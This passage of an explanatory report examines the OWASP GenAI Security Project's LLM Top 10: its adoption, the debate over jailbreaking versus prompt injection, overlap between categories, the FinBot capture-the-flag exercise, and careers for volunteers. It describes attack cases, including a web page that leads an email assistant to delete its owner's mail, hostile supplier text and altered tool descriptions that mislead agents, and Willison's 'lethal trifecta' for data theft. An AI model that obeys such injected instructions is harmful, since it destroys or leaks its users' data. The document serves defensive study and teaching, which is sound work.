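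If a problem could mislead practitioners, OWASP asks people to report it privately to the maintainers, as they would a security flaw, and to include the correct mapping if they know it. This is reasonable, because a compliance officer who trusts a wrong row may conclude that a legal duty has been met when it hasn't. But it also keeps the error out of public view until the maintainers have dealt with it, and people who have already used the row would be better off knowing.

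### Who uses the entries

A crosswalk shows only that OWASP refers to NIST, so it is not evidence that other organisations have adopted the list. NIST's website hosts slides in which Sotiropoulos set out the 2025 entries, but this does not mean that NIST endorses them.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre provides a better example of government use. Its public guidance on AI assistants and agents explains the danger of giving them too much ability to call functions or connect to other systems. The centre calls this "excessive agency", a term it credits to OWASP and adopted because it helped explain the danger. The US health department's advisory of July 2023 shows the drawback of quick adoption, since it cited a draft whose entries OWASP changed within weeks.

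The CSA, one of the bodies that write security standards and controls, organised its own recommendations under the ten entries in OWASP's list rather than only citing it. Under sensitive information disclosure, for example, it recommends encrypting conversation history and controlling who can query retrieved documents.

The category numbers are probably used most in testing tools. Guilherme Junior's crosswalk includes ready-made test settings for Garak and PyRIT, two open-source programs that send hostile prompts to a model and examine the replies. Its summary counts 13 Garak profiles, but its file listing shows only seven, which cover five of the ten LLM entries. One of the five is data and model poisoning. A program that only sends prompts can look for symptoms of poisoning, but it will miss a backdoor unless it happens to use the trigger, so a passing result for poisoning would be much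 weaker evidence of security than one for prompt injection.

Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can use the entries as headings but have to set severity by some other means. An attacker might use prompt injection to make one assistant write a rude summary and another empty the user's inbox. Both flaws belong under the same entry, but a company would pay more for a report of the second.

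In research, the entries serve as index terms. An online index of papers on Guilherme Junior's site tags each work with entry numbers. Its record for Wilson (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, has tags from LLM01 to LLM10 but doesn't specify their edition. The omission doesn't matter for this work, which covers the entire list, but a researcher searching for LLM06 could not tell from the tag alone whether a paper was about leaked data or agents with too much power.

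The download figures are much weaker evidence. OWASP counted over 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, but people can download a free document without using it.

### Would two people choose the same entry?

A shared vocabulary should lead different people to describe the same event in the same way. OWASP's classification of 6,639 records for the 2026 edition is by far the largest use of the categories described here, but the programs that sorted the records could apply a bad rule consistently. Guilherme Junior's set of 50 incidents is small enough for people to check by hand, but it mixes real events with demonstrations by researchers, so anybody who wants to know what has actually happened would need to filter out the demonstrations first. OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* announces a roundup of exploits from April to June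 2026, with six selected cases that can teach readers how attacks work but can't show how common they are.

The direct test is to have two people label the same incidents without consulting each other. Simple agreement flatters them, because two people who both use "prompt injection" for most things will often agree by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

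Suppose two analysts each label 100 incidents, 50 as prompt injection, 30 as excessive agency and 20 as disclosure, and they agree on 70. By chance alone they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the incidents. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be good enough for choosing training topics, but shaky for deciding which of two close categories is more common.

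The same analysts could then label the incidents again, recording cause, weakness and effect separately. If agreement rose sharply, the overlap between entries would have caused most of the earlier disagreement. If it didn't, the incident reports probably contained too little detail, and rearranging the categories would not help.

### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

In version 1.1, OWASP said direct prompt injection was "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and defined it as a malicious user overwriting or revealing the system prompt. The entry's references also mix two subjects, listing research on getting past a model's safety training alongside work on hostile web pages.

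That March, Willison (2024) objected in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing." *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his two definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and Willison does not use the term for attacks without this step. Jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself.

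By these definitions, someone who talks a model into explaining how to make napalm has jailbroken it. The web page that emptied the inbox used prompt injection, and no safety filter had to fail, because deleting mail is a normal task for an email assistant. A web page could also carry text that gets the assistant to produce the napalm recipe, which would be both prompt injection and jailbreaking.

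The distinction affects who acts on the problem. Willison has found that developers who treat the terms as synonyms often ignore prompt injection altogether. They assume it means a model embarrassing its maker, which they reasonably consider the maker's problem. Sander Schulhoff changed his mind about the terms. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he credits an online discussion in which a participant questioned whether Riley Goodside's invisible-text attack was prompt injection.

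OWASP's grouping of jailbreaking with prompt injection is defensible. Attackers often use the same tricks for both, and a developer with a public chatbot has to test for both. Willison's boundary between them is also less sharp than it looks. Nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so a jailbreak typed by a user also joins untrusted text to trusted text. In practice, the two differ in whose protection failed, the developer's or the model maker's.

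OWASP's 2025 edition counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. This is better than treating the two as synonyms, because developers can no longer assume that every prompt injection is an attempt to get forbidden content, such as instructions for making napalm, out of a model. But the list is for application risks, and it still includes attacks on a model with no application around it. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* recommends different defences for each and attributes several breaches in 2025 to confusing the two. Promptfoo makes testing tools, and its claim about the breaches is hard to assess without knowing what else those companies got wrong, but its advice on defences is sound. Testers can follow it under any edition by noting whether an attack got past the application's controls, the model's safety training or both.

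A case from August 2026 is also hard to classify as prompt injection. Willison (2026) described an attack on a coding agent that uses Anthropic's Claude. A safety classifier allowed a malware process to start on the machine, then blocked Claude's command to stop it. A reader pointed out that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection and suggested the term "confused environment attack". OWASP's broader wording, which covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, might still include it. An analyst who records the weakness separately from its cause can leave the name of the cause undecided and isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, as Willison recommends.

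### Overlapping entries and ticked boxes

Giving one empty inbox four labels would be a serious fault in a scientific classification. OWASP does separate some categories. According to Respan, the 2026 edition puts false output under misinformation, unsafe use of output under improper output handling, and checks on what enters the model under prompt injection. These distinctions work for simple cases, but the categories overlap when a coding assistant makes up a command and a build system runs it unchecked, because the output is both false and unsafely used.

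SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 guidance itself emphasises that the risks increasingly overlap. Invicti describes the hidden context exposure entry as more an amplifier of other risks than a separate one, since leaked instructions help an attacker write a better prompt injection and leaked tool descriptions show what an overpowered agent can do.

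The overlap between categories does little harm to someone looking for problems, because a developer can find the delete tool while reading about either prompt injection or excessive agency. It makes incidents hard to count, but otherwise it causes trouble mainly when a company gives each entry to a different team and each team assumes another is dealing with the delete tool. OWASP could publish separate lists of causes, weaknesses and effects, which would be tidier but harder to remember than ten names on one page. Much of the vocabulary's value comes from people remembering it.

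Box-ticking is a more serious problem, and some of the tools built around the list encourage it. The crosswalk's web page invites companies to "score your coverage in 60 seconds" by selecting the frameworks they already implement. A company can improve its score by selecting an information security standard, even if nobody has checked whether its email assistant can delete mail. Users can upload test results to validate the score, which would make it far more meaningful. Respan's tests produce a letter grade that can automatically block a software release. That grade is at least based on real attacks, though Respan warns that a strong resistance rate covers only one run, with one scope and one budget.

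Shing-hon Lau of the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, gave a good reason to use lists when he spoke to ReversingLabs about the Project's governance checklist. He said that a system is hard to secure when it has many connected parts and can output almost anything, and that a checklist helps ensure nobody overlooks the obvious. This modest claim is probably correct, because a team with no list would be more likely to forget the delete tool than a team that ticks boxes carelessly.

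However, a careful review that takes the entries one at a time can still miss dangers that arise from a combination. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A reviewer may find each ability acceptable, since an email assistant has to read mail, but together they let a stranger obtain the owner's secrets by sending the assistant a message. Willison's test is quick, easy to remember and better at catching this combination than ten separate headings, but it only tests for data theft. An assistant could pass it and still delete all of its owner's mail, because the page that emptied the inbox didn't need to send anything out.

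## Joining the project and building a career in AI security

The LLM list has no entry for data that an assistant destroys. Anyone who thinks it needs one can join the Project and argue for it, and some people also join hoping for a new job. Suppose a penetration tester who has spent five years breaking into websites finds the email assistant's delete tool during an assessment. She wants to write up the problem for other people and get her next job in AI security.

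### From the charter to the credits

The OWASP GenAI Security Project encourages contributors to become OWASP members but does not require it, according to its guide for newcomers, *Becoming a Project Contributor*. Ads Dawson, who led version 1.1 of the Top 10 list, said in the WE'RE IN! podcast episode *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models* that some people he spoke to thought they needed a paid subscription.

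The guide starts with the charter, where she can check that her idea is within the Project's scope, and the governance rules, which explain who decides what. The terms on rights come next and are easy to skip. She signs no agreement, but by contributing she gives the Project permanent permission to publish her work under an open licence, and the Project assumes that she has the right to give it. Many employment contracts give the employer rights over work-related writing, so she should check hers before she posts anything. She should also leave out whatever could identify the client.

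Then she picks an initiative from the roadmap, which the Project updates every quarter and which lists each group's leads and Slack channels. She requests access to OWASP's Slack workspace and joins the general channel, #project-genai. The working groups' channels are supposed to start with "#team-genai", but the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Roadmap* lists #team-llm-translations for translators. She also needs a GitHub account. Some groups draft in Google Docs and others on GitHub, where each initiative has had its own area. The Project is consolidating these areas, and until it finishes, asking a lead for the right document is quicker than searching.

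She can now volunteer or, in the guide's words, "lurk and learn for a while". An initiative typically takes a document from first draft to publication in four sprints, which are short, fixed periods of work, and newcomers can join at any stage. Early on, she might draft a scenario in which the assistant empties an inbox. A few weeks later, she would be checking someone else's scenario for mistakes.

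The Project says in the guide that it credits all "significant" contributors in the finished document. OWASP's governance rules extend credit to everyone who contributed or reviewed, so someone who corrected two sentences could be named under those rules but not under the Project's. About 30 active contributors to version 1.1 went unnamed, so a volunteer who hopes to cite the work in a job application should ask early how their group handles credit.

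### What the work involves

| Work | What it takes | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A clear account of one risk, and patience with strangers' comments | How an attack works, in enough detail to explain it |
| Reviewing | Less time, but enough experience to notice a wrong claim | How other specialists reason about the same risk |
| Data | Sorting incidents or matching frameworks, row by row | How much the evidence supports |
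| Translation | Fluency in two languages and some grasp of the subject | The exact meaning of terms that English readers skim |
| Code | Programming skill and a working knowledge of GitHub | How agents and tools fail when they run |

Reviewing is probably the best way for the tester to start, because she can judge whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker long before she knows much about language models.

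Some of the work is not technical. In January 2026, OWASP advertised for one volunteer to run the newsletter and social media and another to organise events. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Virtual and Physical Events Lead (Volunteer)* lists event-planning experience among the qualities of an ideal candidate and treats familiarity with AI security as optional.

People mostly become leads by contributing work that then needs maintaining. Dawson submitted several of the vulnerabilities in the first list, and the group made him responsible for keeping them up to date, which he described as the natural result of submitting them. Leading a whole initiative, however, requires an approved proposal.

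The amount of discussion can be a burden. The LLM list had a Slack channel for each vulnerability, where people could question experts or object to the wording. Dawson enjoyed the debates about prompt injection but eventually muted the channel so he could get some work done.

### Calls, summits and a newsletter

The Project holds an open video call on the second Wednesday of the month at 9 a.m. Pacific, though the January 2026 newsletter calls it both monthly and bi-weekly. Individual groups meet more often. The OWASP GenAI Security Project lists a weekly call for the agent initiative on Tuesdays at 2:30 p.m. Eastern.

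The newsletter is less regular. The OWASP GenAI Security Project offers subscribers monthly updates, but its archive has 18 issues for the 31 months from August 2023 to February 2026, with none between October 2023 and April 2024. The January 2026 issue included an advertisement for someone to run the newsletter and still listed the December 2025 London summit as an upcoming event.

Volunteers meet in person at summits. About 400 people attended the London summit where OWASP released the agentic list. At the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2026, the morning summit required a conference pass, but anyone could attend the afternoon workshop and hackathon for free. OWASP members got $250 off the cheaper of two passes, a discount worth five times the usual annual dues.

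The half-day summit at Infosecurity Europe followed on June 4. The OWASP GenAI Security Project invited security executives, architects and regulators (*OWASP Gen AI Security Summit, London at Infosec Europe*). Lloyds Banking Group explained how it registers its AI agents in one internal marketplace, according to Infosecurity Europe (2026), and the agent initiative said its new research council would sponsor PhD work. The sponsorship could eventually open a paid academic route into the field.

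People who can't travel can attend the virtual summits. The first, in October 2025, had 23 sessions, and the recordings are free on YouTube. The Project also partnered on a later one, CyberRisk Alliance's *Gen AI Application Security & Risk Summit*.

### Attacking a pretend finance department

FinBot is the Project's capture-the-flag exercise, a game in which players complete challenges by attacking a deliberately weak system. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) compares it to Juice Shop, the deliberately insecure online shop OWASP made for teaching web security.

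The pretend company deals with its suppliers through several AI agents, which use working tools to register new suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. A player can plant hostile text in a supplier's details, which can then reach the agents used by the company's administrators, or other customers on the same system. Players can also run their own tool server and change a tool's description to see whether an agent that trusts the description will misbehave.

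The tester's email assistant has one model and one tool, so the path from the hostile message to the empty inbox is short. In FinBot, the agent that reads the hostile text may not be the one that does the damage, so a player has to work out how the instruction passed between them. A written list of risks can describe this, but people learn to trace it by practice.

Before the platform went live, the OWASP GenAI Security Project used FinBot at a hackathon during DEF CON 33, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The hackathon had 100 recorded attendees. After a demonstration, participants built their own insecure agents. Staff from the security companies SPLX and Pensar were there to help them scan the code for flaws.

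### A home for people who already had one

The Project gave active volunteers colleagues, regular meetings and titles that they now put in their biographies. Newcomers to a field usually have to find these through a series of employers. The Project was arguably a professional home in AI for application security practitioners.

But many of these people already belonged to the OWASP community. Dawson calls himself "an OWASP child". The Project's subject was new to him, but he had relied on OWASP's guidance throughout his career in network and application security, and had been active in its Vancouver chapter and then its Toronto one.

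Some of the core team came from outside application security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* lists Dmitry Raidman's background as software supply chains and Bryan Nakayama's as threat intelligence. Ron F. Del Rosario had worked on machine learning security since 2018, five years before the list existed. The claim therefore fits a small, active group better than the whole profession. Asking ordinary members where they turn for help with a hard problem would be a good test, since most of the Project's LinkedIn followers may never have spoken to another member.

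### Four careers

| Person | Before | Work in the Project | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Wilson | Senior posts at Oracle and Citrix; product chief at Contrast Security | Started the LLM list; co-chairs the Project | Product chief, then chief AI officer, at Exabeam |
| Ads Dawson | Security engineer at Sauce Labs, then at Cohere | Led version 1.1 and several entries | AI security researcher at Dreadnode |
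| John Sotiropoulos | Developer, chief architect, then security architect at Kainos | Co-led the LLM list; chairs the agentic list | Head of AI security at Kainos, then founder of Deep Cyber |
| Rock Lambros | Security chief; founder of the consultancy RockCyber | Co-led the 2026 edition | Director of AI standards at Zenity |

Wilson's career shows the smallest change. He moved from product chief at one security company to the same post at another, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Steve Wilson*. Built In's *Steve Wilson* gives his later title as chief AI officer. The list must have helped make him an authority on AI, and he wrote a book on the subject. Still, he was already a senior executive when he started, and many companies were creating posts with "AI" in the title at the time.

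Dawson's AI job came before his volunteering. He was between jobs when an AI company hired him, which he attributes to luck, and he joined the Project to improve his skills for the new role. Stackforce's *Ads Dawson*, an automatically compiled profile, gives the same order, with Cohere starting in March 2023 and OWASP in May. By the time he moved to Dreadnode in October 2024, he had led a release of the list, but he had also spent 19 months securing systems at a company that builds language models, which most employers in the field would value at least as much.

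Sotiropoulos probably gained more from the Project. Alibris' *John Sotiropoulos* describes him as a senior security architect at Kainos who already co-leads the list, and by 2025 OWASP was describing him as the company's head of AI security. Kainos' *AI Cyber Security Services* cites his OWASP posts to promote the company's services, so Kainos saw commercial value in his volunteering. He also represented OWASP in a US government consortium on AI safety, a seat he could not have held without it. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *John Sotiropoulos*, he has since written the British government's guide to implementing its AI security code and now sits on a European standards committee. However, he was already responsible for AI security at Kainos when he was an architect, so the company might have promoted him anyway.

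Lambros is the clearest case of volunteer work turning into paid work. A podcast biography, *Rock Lambros*, lists his own company as his only employer and describes him as already co-leading several of the Project's initiatives. In what seems to be a later biography, *Kyriakos Lambros*, he works for Zenity on standards for AI agents and deals directly with OWASP, a job that closely resembles his volunteer work. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Rock Lambrose* (the misspelling is the Project's), he also had 30 years of experience, which few newcomers can offer an employer.

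Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, by contrast, has become well known in AI security without leaving auditing. He was a founding member in 2023, went on to lead the Data Security initiative, and created the Project's largest crosswalk. CyberRisk Alliance's *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior* still lists his occupation as senior IT auditor at a multinational company. His path may suit people who want to work on AI security without changing careers.

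All five are easy to find because they did well, while volunteers who left without hearing from employers are unlikely to have published biographies. People already moving towards AI security, such as Dawson, were also the most likely to sign up, and many of them would have advanced without the Project. A researcher could get a much better answer by comparing the jobs that the 96 people credited in version 1.1 held in 2023 and 2026 with those of similar volunteers on other OWASP projects. This would show whether the LLM volunteers moved into AI security more often, but it would not completely separate the effect of volunteering from the interest that led people to volunteer.

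### What employers request

Employers mention OWASP's LLM list, but nobody seems to have counted how often. For *I Analyzed 100 AI Cybersecurity Job Postings So You Don’t Have To*, Josh (2026) read 100 advertisements in which AI was central to the job. OWASP's lists were the second most mentioned framework, after NIST's, but he counted the web Top 10 and the LLM list together. He names CrowdStrike as one employer that asked for the LLM list, in an advertisement for a sales engineer for a product that protects AI systems. The job offered $135,000 to $205,000.

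His figures warrant some caution, partly because he promotes a training community. He also reports that 45% of the advertisements mention LLM security or prompt injection, while only 30% mention large language models. Both figures can be right only if many advertisements mention prompt injection without using the term "large language model" or its abbreviation.

A larger survey suggests weaker demand. Pixee's *What 5,197 Job Postings Reveal About AppSec Hiring* (2026) covers application security jobs advertised on one specialist site. Of these, 85 (1.6%) had AI in the title. Pixee could analyse the full text of 636, of which 132 mentioned AI. Most of those employers wanted somebody to use AI or to fill a dedicated AI security post. In 24 advertisements, fewer than 4% of the 636, AI was mainly a source of attacks to defend against, which is the subject of the LLM list. Pixee sells software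 for repairing security flaws, and many of the advertisements were duplicates, but the share would probably be small even without these problems.

Beginners face the hardest market. Josh classed 7% of the advertisements in his sample as entry-level, and Pixee found 1.9% open to junior candidates. SiliconANGLE reported that advertisements for senior-titled posts in the G7 countries grew by 65% in six months, while those for junior-titled posts grew by 5.9%. When Cisco asked security leaders what entry-level candidates lacked, 49% said hands-on experience with AI agents and 48% said technical depth in security.

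This makes FinBot more useful to the tester than rereading the list. She can describe an attack she carried out on a group of agents and explain how she would have stopped it. Her five years of experience also help, since most of the jobs are for people who already know security.

Courses use the list as teaching material. *Securing the LLM Stack*, a session run by the engineers' association IEEE, introduces it to people who know the web Top 10, and Wilson's book has a chapter on it. In Josh's sample of job advertisements, the most requested certificate was the CISSP, a general qualification for experienced security staff, which appeared in 24% of them. Knowing the ten categories helps a candidate follow an interviewer's questions, but it does not replace a qualification like the CISSP.

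### Five sponsors with new owners

CrowdStrike's product came out of its purchase of Pangea, a former sponsor of the Project. Four other sponsors have been sold: SPLX to Zscaler, Calypso AI to F5, Lakera to Check Point and Prompt Security to SentinelOne. OWASP wrote in March 2026 that the sales underscored the "foundational role" of the Project's frameworks in shaping the market.

The sales show that large security companies wanted AI security products, but not that the Project caused the demand or made these five firms more attractive. Startups that pay for sponsorship already have money and want publicity, often because they are looking for customers or a buyer. Large companies were adding AI agents to their products and needed to protect those agents, so they could have bought the same startups even if OWASP had never published a list.

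Five sales would be 18% of the 28 sponsors OWASP named in its announcements of November 2024, April 2025 and March 2026, but less than 4% of the 140 sponsors reported in CyberRisk Alliance's *Scott Clinton*. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the announcements and may include companies that supported the Project in other ways. Even a reliable percentage would mean little without the rate for similar startups that did not sponsor the Project.

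F5's purchase of Calypso AI is an awkward example for OWASP's argument, because the announcement celebrating the purchase also welcomed F5 as a new sponsor. In this case, the purchase may have led to the sponsorship. Sponsorship could still have helped a startup a little by putting its name in front of buyers. The best evidence of that would be statements from the buyers about how they chose.

### Who can afford to volunteer

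The Project doesn't pay its contributors. The events lead finds speakers, handles registration and measures attendance, which companies normally pay people to do. In return, the Project offers experience, contacts and public recognition. OWASP does spend money on summits, even when the organiser works for free.

An employer can make volunteering much easier. Lambros's job at Zenity includes work with OWASP. His colleague Kayla Underkoffler handles AI security and policy advocacy there and led entries on the agentic list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Kayla Underkoffler*. Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides list both among the nine members of the agent initiative's core team. A hospital's only security engineer, or a parent whose employer sees no benefit in the work, would have to do it in the evening. These people may know things about defending a small organisation that a standards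 director does not.

Time zones add to the problem. In winter, the monthly open call starts at 5 p.m. in London, 10:30 p.m. in Bengaluru and 2 a.m. in Tokyo, and the agent initiative's weekly call starts at 1 a.m. in Bengaluru. Pixee counted more application security job advertisements in Bengaluru than in any American city. Slack and shared documents let people contribute at any hour, but those who always miss the live calls will find it harder to become known to the leads.

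OWASP's local chapters help a little. The London chapter advertised the Infosecurity Europe summit to its members, and Dawson has hosted a monthly online practice session for the Vancouver chapter. The chapters belong to the foundation rather than the Project, so whether one holds a meeting on AI depends on who runs it.

Translation has widened access. OWASP's charter makes it a goal, and volunteers have produced material in Portuguese, German, French, Hindi, Persian, Simplified Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, according to OWASP's history of the Project. The LLM list is also available in Greek and Korean. Developers can use these versions to learn about prompt injection without reading English, but they still need English to follow the newsletter or most of the instructions for joining.

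The translations also fall behind. In August 2026, OWASP presented the new edition in English alongside translations of the previous one, so a Korean team using its translation would still be labelling problems with the 2025 numbers. A newcomer who reads both languages could start by translating the 2026 entries without knowing how to attack AI systems.
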